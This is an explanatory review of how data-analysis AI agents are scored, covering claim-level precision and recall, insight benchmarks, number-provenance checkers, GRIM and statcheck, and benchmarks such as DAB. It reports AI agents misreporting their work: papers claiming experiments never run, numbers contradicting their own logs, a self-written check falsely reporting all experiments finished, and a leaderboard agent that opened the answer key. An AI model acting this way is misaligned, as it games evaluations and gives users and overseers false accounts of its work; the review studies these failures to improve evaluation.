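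Many questions don't define a set, so the designer lists the facts that a good answer would state. This list may go out of date as the data change. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, give the example of a question about last week's audience sizes, which has a new answer every week. They write the reference answer as a Python function that can query the live data during the test.

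A model judge then splits both the agent's response and the function's output into claims. It keeps every claim in the response, but only those reference claims that bear on the question. It pairs the claims one to one, with no partial credit. If the agent stated *s* claims, the reference contains *e* claims and *m* of them match:

- precision = *m* / *s*
- recall = *m* / *e*
- overlap = *m* / (*s* + *e* − *m*)

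The third measure, which Tamhane and colleagues call accuracy, is the number of matching claims divided by the number of distinct claims in the two lists together. It always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks individual answers in the same order as F1 but gives lower values. The lease answer, for instance, has an F1 of 0.8 and an accuracy of 6/9, or 0.67.

In one worked example, a user wanted a model that would flag credit card accounts at risk of default. The agent made about 14 claims, the reference had about 12, and five matched. Precision was 5/14 (36%), recall 5/12 (42%) and overlap 5/21 (24%). Choosing the wrong version of the datasets counted against the agent twice, because including the wrong datasets lowered precision and omitting the right ones lowered recall.

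To test the method, the researchers compared the judge's pass or fail verdicts on 53 cases with those of three experts who rated an Adobe agent's responses. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The judge's published precision and recall can also be used to calculate how many cases the judge and the experts agreed on.

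| Reference given to the judge | Correlation | Cases in agreement | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.379 | 17 of 53 | about 70,000 |
| Instructions in words | 0.331 | 33 of 53 | 29,200 |
| Code | 0.427 | 34 of 53 | about 24,600 |

The rise from 0.331 to 0.427, which Tamhane and colleagues describe as a 29% improvement, amounts to one more case in agreement. More importantly, the judge did worse than chance without a reference, when it had to devise its own tests and checked each response only against the final checks listed in the agent's own instructions. Even with code, agreement on 34 of 53 cases is too low to rely on the judge for individual verdicts. The cases also didn't fully test live references, because the functions in this benchmark retrieved a stored specification instead of recomputing an answer.

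Code doesn't determine what belongs on the list either. If the function omits part of the question, an agent that answers that part loses precision, while an agent that ignores it isn't penalized.

*T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of key points for whole reports. It has 910 questions about 457 industrial tables. For each question, three language models each wrote a report, and GPT-4o extracted 5 to 10 key points from each report. Human annotators then checked the points and trimmed them to an average of 4.75 per question. This takes less work than having experts write every list from scratch, but the lists are unlikely to include a finding that all three models missed.

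T2R-bench scores a report's numerical accuracy and its coverage separately. To check the numbers, software extracts the sentences that contain figures and turns them into questions, which three code-writing models answer from the table. If at least two agree, the benchmark compares their answer with the figure in the report; otherwise it drops the figure. The dropped figures probably include many of the harder calculations, where errors are more likely, so the accuracy scores may be too high.

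Coverage depends on how closely each sentence resembles each key point, as measured by BERTScore. The benchmark treats these similarities as probabilities and calculates:

coverage = *I*(*K*; *S*) / *H*(*K*)

Here *I*(*K*; *S*) is the mutual information between key points and sentences, which measures how much knowing a sentence reduces uncertainty about which key point it matches. *H*(*K*) is the entropy of the key points, which is highest when they all have equal weight.

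This formula has two weaknesses. First, BERTScore barely distinguishes right numbers from wrong ones, so "South's revenue fell by $6,000" would cover the point that it fell by $1,600 almost as well as the correct sentence would. Second, the formula can fail to penalize an omission. Suppose there are three key points, and a report has two sentences that each match a different key point perfectly and have no similarity to the others. The third key point then has a weight of zero and drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, so coverage is 100% although a third of the content is missing. Real similarities are never quite zero, which reduces the effect, but a coverage score of 45% still doesn't mean that a report contained 45% of the key points.

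### Sets of expert insights

The most open-ended tasks give the agent a table and a general goal, and leave it to find whatever matters. Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024) made such tasks gradable in *InsightBench* by planting findings in the data. They generated 100 business datasets of 500 rows each, with built-in trends such as a steady rise in the time it takes to resolve technical incidents. The datasets have 475 insights in total. A model judge rates how well each one matches the closest insight in the agent's answer, and the score is the average of these ratings.

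This is a form of recall, so wrong and irrelevant findings don't lower the score. An agent could score well by reporting every trend it could think of. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this in *InsightEval*. They also found faults in the lists, including vague goals, questions about columns that didn't exist, and two versions of the insight that most hardware incidents involved printers. Their revised benchmark has 1,000 insights, ten for each of 100 datasets. A language model helped write them, and people checked them.

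It scores answers in both directions:

- recall: for each expected insight, take the rating of its best match in the agent's answer, then average
- precision: for each of the agent's insights, take the rating of its best match on the expert list, then average

The best of the ten systems tested, Agent Poirot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a recall of 0.55, a precision of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.59. These scores are average similarity ratings, so a recall of 0.55 doesn't mean that the agent found 55% of the insights. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and multi-agent systems tended to rank higher.

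Precision was higher than recall for all ten systems. Zhu, Song and colleagues conclude that agents stick to findings they are confident about and repeat themselves. Repetition can produce this pattern. An agent that reported North's growth in five wordings would have high precision, because all five insights match well, but would have covered only one item on the list. However, the average gap was only about 0.02, which is weak evidence of a general tendency.

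### Valid findings that are not on the list

Measuring precision against an expert list counts every unlisted finding as an error, even if it is true. Suppose the agent gives all six expected claims about the shop and adds that North overtook South in revenue and that North's share rose from 45.5% to 62.1%. Both additions are true and useful, but they lower precision to 6/8, or 75%.

Something like this may have happened in the credit card example. The unmatched claims included five proposed input variables that were not in the reference, such as the credit limit and the interest rate. Tamhane and colleagues count these against precision, although both are plausible predictors of default. If all five were acceptable and the grader left them out of the calculation, precision would be 5/9, or 56%, instead of 36%.

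InsightEval gives unlisted findings a second chance. The first round counts an insight as correct if its best match on the expert list is rated above 5. Three language models then review the rest, and an insight passes if at least two of them accept it. With *M* insights accepted in the first round, *N* rejected and *C* of those rescued, the novelty score is:

novelty = (*M* + *C*) / (*M* + *N*)

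Despite its name, this is the share of all findings that either round accepted. It reached 76.2% for the agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The largest relative gain from the second round was 13.3%, for the agent based on DeepSeek-V3. The judges accepted about 13 of that agent's unlisted findings for every 100 that matched the list.

So scoring against expert lists seems to penalise valid findings that the lists omit, though the size of the penalty is uncertain. The judges received the goal, a description of the table's columns and the earlier insights, which is enough to decide whether a finding is plausible but usually not enough to check a number. Some of the findings they accepted may be false, and they may have rejected true ones that sounded odd. Zhu, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are "representative rather than exhaustive".

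A better approach is to score precision by checking every claim against the data, as BI-Bench does with database queries, and to use the expert list only for recall. The two extra claims about the shop would then pass, and precision would be 100%. An answer would still get no recall credit for an important discovery that the expert missed, so a person would have to review such findings or add them to the list for the next version.

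### Cautious answers and long answers

An agent can often raise its factuality by making fewer claims and its completeness by making more. Here are three possible answers to the manager's question, scored against the six expected claims. For simplicity, every claim that isn't on the list is wrong.

| Answer | Claims stated | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
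| Moderate | 5 | 4 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Long | 12 | 6 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

Real systems can be more accurate than complete, or the reverse. In both incomplete answers from GDP.xlsx, every item listed for the requested set was correct, whereas GPT-5 did better on completeness than on accuracy in DAComp. For a given model, the trade-off between the two depends on how much it says, but a better model can improve both. In T2R-bench, the models with the most accurate numbers generally had the best coverage too.

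The scoring rule determines how sure an agent should be before it adds a claim. Suppose a possible claim has probability *p* of being correct and on the list.

| Scoring rule | Adding the claim raises the expected score if |
|---|---|
| Precision only | *p* is greater than the answer's current precision |
| Recall only, as in InsightBench | *p* is greater than zero |
| F1 | *p* is greater than half the current F1 |
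| Strict pass with completeness and exclusivity criteria | *p* is greater than 50% |

The rule for F1 follows from writing it as 2*m* / (*s* + *e*). One more claim adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so it raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. An agent whose answer has an F1 of 0.8 therefore gains on average by adding a claim that is 45% likely to be right, though few managers would want it to state as fact something that is more likely false than true. Training agents to maximise F1 may encourage such claims, much as ordinary right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing.

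The 50% threshold is more reasonable for closed sets, but it treats a missing item and a false one as equally harmful. If missing a lease does far more harm than spending a few minutes checking a wrong one, the agent should include doubtful leases and label them as such. That answer could still fail an exclusivity criterion unless the rubric allows a separate list of uncertain cases.

### What a combined score hides

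The lease answer had an F1 of 0.8 because it found six of nine leases and added none that didn't qualify. An answer with 11 leases, eight of them right, would also have an F1 of 0.8, with 73% precision and 89% recall. The landlord could find its three false entries by looking up the 11 leases, but would have to search the whole workbook again to find the three that the first answer missed. Anyone choosing between the two agents therefore needs to see precision and recall separately.

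Adding scores for style makes the problem worse. In the credit card example, the response picked the wrong datasets and defined default incorrectly. Tamhane and colleagues' judge gave it 2.1 out of 9 for overlap with the reference, but 8.5 for tone and 8.0 for clarity, so its overall score was a middling 5.1.

T2R-bench has the same weakness. Its overall score is the average of numerical accuracy, coverage and general quality, which a model judge assesses. DeepSeek-R1 came first among 25 models with 62.7, but it scored 53.5 for accuracy, 45.1 for coverage and 89.5 for general quality. Human experts who wrote reports for 50 of the questions scored 89.3 overall. The models had no tools and are now dated, so this gap is weak evidence about current agents. The breakdown by table size still shows how the average hides failures.

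| DeepSeek-R1's score | Single tables | Tables with more than 50,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical accuracy | 74.6 | 28.4 |
| Coverage | 60.6 | 21.1 |
| General quality | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Average | 75.1 | 46.4 |

On the largest tables, accuracy and coverage fell by more than 60%, while the average fell by 38%. The scores dropped partly because the researchers cut off any table that was too long for the model, so some rows were missing from its input. General quality hardly changed, even though completeness of content is one of its five components, so the reports on the largest tables apparently still read as complete.

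## Tracing a reported number to the calculation behind it

Suppose the agent analysing the shop's sales saves every query result in a file and then writes "North took $4,400 in the second quarter", but the figure is South's. A search of the files for 4,400 will still find a match. To catch the error, a checker has to find the calculation that produced the number and confirm that it measured what the claim describes. This tests the number's provenance, the record of which data and calculation produced it.

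Provenance is a separate test from factuality because a claim can pass one and fail the other.

| Claim | True of the shop? | Matches a recorded calculation? |
|---|---|---|
| "The average order rose to $33.14", from total revenue divided by total orders | Yes | Yes |
| "The average order stayed at $35", from a file that gives 35 as the average order | No | Yes |
| "Revenue rose by $600", with no calculation in the files | Yes | No |
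| "North took $4,400" | No | No |

A provenance check would pass the false $35 because the agent did calculate it, using the wrong formula. However, the check needs no reference answer, so it also works on questions that nobody has answered yet.

### The Into the Unknown benchmark

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 follow-up research questions. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the questions based on their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions that a follow-up had to meet. It ran experiments and submitted a new paper with code and logs. The agents were told in advance that the numbers in their papers had to be traceable to the logs.

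Nine agents produced 135 submissions. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each one four times on integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard. None passed all three tests, and 114 failed on integrity. The judge found 90 papers that did not match their code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 that reported work the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one fault.

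GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and none of its 15 papers had contradictory numbers. Contradictory numbers appeared in 3 papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 by Claude Opus 5.5 and between 11 and 14 by each of the other six agents. A submission failed on integrity if it failed a single criterion, so these counts don't show how many numbers were wrong or where the wrong ones came from.

### Invented or misattributed

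Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the same submissions number by number, after first breaking down the judge's verdicts by type of criterion. Submissions failed 52% of the checks that compared the paper with the code and 38% of the checks on tracing numbers. They failed only 1% of the checks against hard-coded values, which an agent types into its code instead of computing.

They then labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 submissions, one of which had no suitable numbers. The annotators saw the passage around each number and the three closest matches in the agent's files, and could open other files.

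| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A result in the files gives this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value exists only for a different experiment, measure or run |
| Not found | 6 | Nothing in the files supports the value |
| Not a claim | 45 | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake |

Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that software had already traced, and reweighting it to represent all the numbers in the papers lowered the share to 81%. The remaining 19% is an upper estimate for invented numbers. It is based on only six claims, some of which seem to be figures quoted from other papers or calculated during writing and never saved.

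The misattributed numbers followed a few patterns, most of which could easily occur in a sales report.

| Pattern | Case from the AI-written papers | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 was the standard deviation of a different run | The median order reported as the average |
| Wrong method or group | A score of 0.9992 for the new method belonged to the baseline | South's revenue reported as North's |
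| Wrong level | One run's result appeared as the average of three runs | South's 200 orders reported as the total |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 was a running time of 1.57 seconds | A 4.8-second query reported as 4.8% growth |

### How the checker works

Searching the files for the reported value, the obvious automatic check, accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims in the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled. The files contain so many numbers that almost any value has a match. When the researchers changed reported values slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

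Their own checker uses no language model and has four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The checker collects numbers that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts and years. It also records each number's context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
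2. **Match the values.** It looks for entries that round to the reported number at the reported precision. It searches only result files and logs, because a number in the agent's own prose or code is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. **Score the context.** It compares the words around the claim with the words that label each matching entry.
4. **Compare with decoys.** It repeats the scoring for ten nearby values that the paper did not report. If any decoy scores as high as the real value, the match could be a coincidence.

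If the claim's context has *c* distinct words, *b* of them also label the entry, and the two sets together contain *u* distinct words, then:

score = *b* / (√*u* × √*c*)

The checker certifies a claim if the claim's best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. It labels any other claim "untraced" if no suitable entry has the value, and "unattributed" otherwise.

Suppose the shop's files contain the entry "average order overall: 33.142857", and the report contains the claim "the average order rose to $33.14". The value matches after rounding. Without words such as "the" and "to", the claim has three words (average, order, rose), two of which appear in the entry. The claim and entry together have four distinct words, so the score is 2 / (√4 × √3) = 0.58. The decoys run from 33.04 to 33.24 in steps of 0.02, skipping 33.14. None of them is in the files, so the checker certifies the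 claim.

In one case from the study, a paper reported a quantum-physics entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched. The better match, 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified the claim. In another case, a paper gave 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a component of its model. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11. The checker left the claim unattributed, and the annotators agreed that the number had the wrong source.

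The second case was close to the threshold. Counting shared words also has a weakness, because one wrong word out of four can misattribute a number without lowering the score much. If the report said "South's average order rose to $33.14", the score would be 2 / (√5 × √4) = 0.45, and the checker would accept a false claim.

Even so, most of the improvement on the labelled claims came from the context score, which raised the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise this share further, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker would certify from 18.9% to 1.3%. The context score therefore protects mainly against misattributed numbers, and the decoys against invented ones.

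### How far to trust its verdicts

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims (excluding settings and extraction errors), and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The true figure may be slightly lower, because an annotator who relabelled 20 claims changed five of them, always towards "wrong source".

The checker certifies only about 23% of the claims in a typical paper, and most of the claims it leaves out are sound. Annotators could trace 80 of the 126 claims it did not certify. Many of those 80 came from sentences that report several results at once, which reduces the overlap in wording.

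Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions and the same three matches. The comparison below uses the 129 claims that were not used to tune any method. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among those | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
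| Both the checker and Claude | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The model found far more of the traceable claims than the checker did, at the same precision, but it also accepted more unsupported ones. Of the 53 unsupported claims among all 211, the model accepted 19, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted 7. The sample also overstates the model's precision, because it contains a larger share of easily traced numbers than a whole paper does. Among claims that the checker left uncertified, only 40 of the model's 50 acceptances were right. On a whole paper, its precision would probably be nearer 85%.

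It is sensible to accept the claims that both methods accept and have a person review the rest, starting with those that both reject. Another advantage of the checker is that it gives the same result every time and shows which entry the result is based on. The model depended on the checker to find the matching entries.

When the researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (only four submissions), 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. They conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers, and that the difference is not due to files that are easier to read. That conclusion is too strong, because the checker certified only about a third of traceable claims in the labelled samples. At that rate, it could not have certified 76% of a paper's numbers even if all of them were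 traceable. GPT-6 Astra probably also labels its results more clearly, which is good but different from reporting more traceable numbers.

The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had an average of only 2.4 criteria per paper on tracing numbers, so it may have checked only the headline results.

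### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both judge and contestant, so another judge might disagree with its verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions for integrity with the same rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30 verdicts. Each judge gave consistent verdicts when it graded a submission again, so random variation does not explain the gap.

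Both judges ranked the developers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. One judge was an Anthropic model, so self-preference is an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's lead. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to rule out chance, and the two judges ran in different software. The ranking of developers is better supported than any particular pass rate, including the original integrity check's 21 of 135.

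### Checks that need no files

A manager who receives only a finished report cannot trace its numbers, but can sometimes find errors by checking whether the numbers are possible given the others. Psychology researchers have used this kind of check for years to find errors in papers written by people.

The tool statcheck checks reported significance tests. A paper usually reports a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so statcheck recalculates it from them. A *t* statistic of 1.50 with 60 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.14, so a paper that reports 0.03 contains an error. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) separates ordinary inconsistencies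 from decision errors like this one, where the correct p-value reverses the conclusion. An earlier study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers.

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced, checks averages of whole numbers. Suppose 20 customers rate the shop from 1 to 5, and the report gives a mean of 3.47. The documentation for a program called *grim test* uses the same figures. The test has three steps:

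1. Multiply the mean by the number of ratings: 3.47 × 20 = 69.4.
2. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so try the nearest ones, 69 and 70.
3. Divide again: 69 / 20 = 3.45 and 70 / 20 = 3.50.

No set of 20 whole-number ratings has a mean of 3.47, so either the mean or the number of customers is wrong.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. They found at least one impossible mean in 36 of these. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed an error.

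The test loses power as samples grow. With 20 ratings, only 20 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so the test catches about 80% of random errors. With 75 ratings it catches about 25%, and with 100 it catches none, because every ending can occur (347 / 100 is 3.47, for example). The test can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes critics who said some means in a study of smell were impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which allowed finer averages.

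GRIM cannot test the shop's average order, since orders in dollars and cents can average to any number of cents, but it can test percentages. If the report gives South's share of the 350 second-quarter orders as 57.2%, the figure is impossible, because 200 orders are 57.1% and 201 are 57.4%. If the report gives 42.9%, the figure passes, even though it is North's share. The test is therefore better at catching typing errors and invented numbers than misattributed numbers, which usually pass because they are correct for something else.

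### Stopping wrong numbers before publication

An agent's software can also control which numbers reach the report. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a research agent that does this for result tables. Before the model starts writing, SAGE gives it a list of the measured values it may report. Afterwards, a program compares every number in the tables with the recorded results, allowing a difference of 1%, and replaces any that don't match with dashes. SAGE also rejects drafts that have no measured results or that name experimental conditions that never existed.

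SAGE produced measured results on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for a version without its system for diagnosing failed experiments. A model judge gave eight SAGE papers an average of 6.75 out of 10 and six papers from the simpler version an average of 5.00. Three human reviewers also preferred SAGE's work on the six machine-learning topics. These gains are poor evidence that the table filter works, because the versions differed mainly in how they recovered from failure. Ma and colleagues do not report how many false numbers the filter removed.

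They are more informative about its side effects. In a paper on *E. coli* metabolism, the text gave a growth rate of 0.4678 per hour, which SAGE had measured, but the table showed dashes in its place. One table bolded a blank cell as the best result. The paper scored 5, while the simpler version scored 6 for a paper that contained no measurements and said so. A separate bug in handling commas turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and removed 24 correct values from one paper before the researchers fixed it.

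SAGE checks the numbers in tables but not descriptions of methods, a gap that Ma and colleagues acknowledge. One of its papers named Friedman-1, a standard test dataset, although the experiment had used California housing data. There seems to be a second gap. As they describe it, the filter checks whether a value is among the recorded results, but not whether it belongs in that cell. A table that gave North's revenue as $4,400 would pass. So would one that gave total revenue as $11,700, which is within 1% of the correct $11,600.

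Other systems tie each number to a particular result. In *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a framework for trading agents, the model labels each number with the tool call, field or run it came from. The software checks only that source, so a matching value from another run does not count. For a calculated figure, it checks the result and looks for evidence for each input. Files that the model wrote or edited do not count as evidence, because the model could otherwise write a number to a file and cite it. These checks do not guarantee that units or interpretations are right.

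*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that tags each claim with its source, such as a line number in a log, as it drafts. The agent checks the tags before writing the paper and checks the claims again afterwards, because rewording can introduce new errors. When the researchers reran the submitted code, the agent's main score matched its paper in all 12 cases they could test, while the worst of the four rival systems matched in 42%. The same team designed both the agent and the audit, and this test covers only the main score in each paper.

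*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and marks a number on screen as verified only if it is linked to an authoritative data value and passes a fixed check. This fits the evidence from Alfaqeeh and colleagues better than blanking out numbers does, because most of the numbers their checker could not certify were sound.

### From research papers to business reports

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from AI-written science papers in one benchmark, and their checker would need changes before it could check a sales report. It skips whole numbers, which make up all but two of the 18 figures in the two-region table ($27.50 and $33.14). It also needs saved result files with descriptive labels, but a business agent may run a query, read the answer and keep no record.

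Misattribution seems to be common in business data. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on company filings and checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims passed the first check but not the second. In one case, Claude read a $542 entry in a JPMorgan executive pay table as thousands of dollars and reported $0.54 million. The researchers chose many questions with traps of this kind, so the percentages may be lower for ordinary questions. The percentages also include claims with correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

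A perfect record of where each number came from would still not catch a wrong calculation. A report that gives revenue as $18,800 after the join that counts North twice has copied the query's result correctly, but the result is wrong. An agent's own checks can also repeat its mistakes. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completeness check based on the same schedule. The check reported that all 41 experiments had finished.

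## What benchmarks of data-analysis agents show

Most benchmarks of data-analysis agents compare only the final answer with a reference. This measures how often agents fail, but a failure is not always a numerical hallucination, and an answer marked correct can contain one.

| Reply | Usual mark | Numerical hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| "$35", the simple average of the two regions | Wrong | Yes, a bad calculation |
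| "$27.50", the first-quarter figure | Wrong | Yes, a misattributed number |
| "$31", with no calculation behind it | Wrong | Yes, an invented number |
| "I can't work this out from the data" | Wrong | No |
| No reply before the time limit | Wrong | No |
| "$33.14, up from $25" | Often right | Yes, because the first-quarter average was $27.50 |

A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were numerical hallucinations. Someone has to read the agent's queries and code to tell the first three replies apart. Only some benchmarks include this check, usually for a sample of failures.

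### Two early benchmarks

InfiAgent-DABench (2024) tests agents on questions about CSV files, which they answer in a fixed format so that a program can mark them. It now looks close to solved. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 92.8% for Kimi K2 Instruct, a 2025 model, on "DAEval Verified", which appears to be a checked version of the same questions. The figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide.

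DSBench, from the same year, is harder. Its 466 analysis tasks come from modelling competitions and involve long instructions and several tables. The best agent in the original tests solved 34% of them, but this is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

High scores on old public tests are hard to interpret because models may have seen the questions in training. Brown (2026) tested for this in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, a study for the database company ClickHouse. Brown gave models the first 60% of the text of questions from Spider, a public benchmark from 2018, and asked them to write the rest. The closest model's completions had a similarity of 0.89 out of 1 to the original wording. On ClickHouse's own unpublished questions, the average similarity was 0.06.

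### The Data Agent Benchmark

Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) to resemble the databases of real companies. They first interviewed six companies that were developing data agents and found four recurring difficulties: data in several database systems, identifiers that differ between systems, facts recorded in free text, and questions that need specialist knowledge.

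DAB has 104 questions about 17 datasets. Company data are confidential, so the researchers took public datasets and damaged them on purpose. One book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and the agent has to match the two. In a dataset on government contracts, some identifiers have the letter O in place of a zero. An amount of $1.5 million may appear as "1.5M", in words, or as "$1,050,000 + $450,000". Agents have to reconcile identifiers in 73% of the questions and extract facts from text in 84%.

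DAB's scoring program searches each reply for the correct answer and ignores any false statements around it, so "$33.14, up from $25" would pass even if only the first figure were correct. DAB also excludes open-ended questions, because they have no single stable answer. The researchers' example, "why are my sales going down?", is close to what the shop's manager wants to know.

GPT-5.5 had the best first-attempt score, 57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 48%. With five attempts per question, GPT-5.5 answered 70% of questions correctly at least once. These scores give every dataset equal weight, although one dataset has 13 questions and another has two. If every question counts equally, GPT-5.5's first-attempt score is about 55%.

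The agents had notes on how the researchers had damaged the data, but removing the notes changed scores by at most 4 points. On one question, a note about damaged identifiers that mattered only for other questions led an agent to change its correct answer to a wrong one.

To classify the failures, GPT-5 read one failed run per question for each agent, and GPT-5.4 then repeated the exercise.

| Failure | Example | Share according to GPT-5 | Share according to GPT-5.4 |
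|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | A search for a book's publication year picks up digits from its ISBN | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | Averaging each book's average rating instead of all the ratings | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | Looking for a book's language in the wrong column | 11% | 13% |
| No attempt | The agent refuses without using any tool | 1% | 1% |

The wrong plan in the table is the same mistake as the one behind the shop's $35 average order. Faulty implementation was the most common label from both judges, followed by wrong plans, with wrong data well behind. The gap between the first two was wide in GPT-5's labels but almost absent in GPT-5.4's. A researcher who checked 30 of GPT-5's labels fully agreed with 20 of them, so the exact shares are unreliable.

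None of DAB's failure categories covers a number with no source. The researchers derived the categories from 30 failures on a single dataset, and an invented number would have to go under one of them. DAB is therefore good evidence that agents often miscalculate, but it doesn't measure how often they invent numbers.

Text extraction caused many of the implementation errors. Agents relied almost entirely on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. In a cancer dataset, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so some patients were recorded as the wrong sex. Any percentage calculated from the sex column would be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

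ClickHouse's test applied the same failure categories to newer models. Brown took 201 questions that staff had asked the company's internal analytics agent and rebuilt the data with made-up names and figures. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest of 28 models in September 2026, at 76.6%. For every model that failed often enough to analyse, wrong plans accounted for 53% to 82% of failures, and almost none came from queries that would not run. Current models therefore seem to have more trouble choosing what to calculate than writing valid code. However, ClickHouse sells database software, and its test lacks most of the deliberate damage to data that makes implementation difficult in DAB.

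One outside submission to DAB initially included runs in which the agent had looked up the answers. The developer esagduyu (2026), in *[Leaderboard] LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)* reported 58.0% on an earlier, 54-question version of DAB. One of DAB's creators questioned the 95% score on a set of news articles and asked for the full logs. These showed that the agent had opened the answer key in some runs and downloaded the articles' correct labels in others. After esagduyu counted the 18 affected runs as failures, the news score fell to 15% and the overall score to 50.5%. DAB's maintainers have not confirmed the corrected figure.

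The published DAB scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

### When the same agent runs again

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis had 26 models answer 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times each (*Announcing AA-AnalystAgent*, 2026). It ranks the models by the share of questions they got right on all five attempts. This consistency matters because a manager usually asks a question once and needs that answer to be right.

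| Model | Average attempt | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 41% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in all five runs on 41% of the questions. If the runs were independent, each with a 64% chance of success, that figure would be only 11%, but errors cluster here as they did in the test by Kelly and colleagues. The model was right at least once on 81% of the questions, so it was right in some runs and wrong in others on 40%, and never right on 19%. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would expose many errors on the questions it gets right only some of the time, but might miss a mistake that it makes every time.

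These scores date from August 2026, and stronger models have since come out. The top three were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 49%. Only four questions separated first place from third, too few to establish which of the three is best.

Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten models, allowing more than one label for each. In 57% of them, the model chose a wrong interpretation or source early and defended it to the end. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) reports a similar pattern in DAB, where agents often kept to their first plan after the data contradicted it. Such an agent may calculate correctly and still report a number that doesn't answer the user's question.

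The models also failed in different ways. Errors of modelling, scaling or aggregation appeared in 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. Grok 4.5 was less likely than most to misread technical terms, but in 54% of its failures it favoured its own assumptions over the documents' contents.

*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła et al., 2026) studied repeatability on a more open-ended task, using a simulated supply chain in which some producers shipped poor-quality goods. No column recorded quality, so the agent had to infer from orders and sales which supplier-product combinations had caused the problems.

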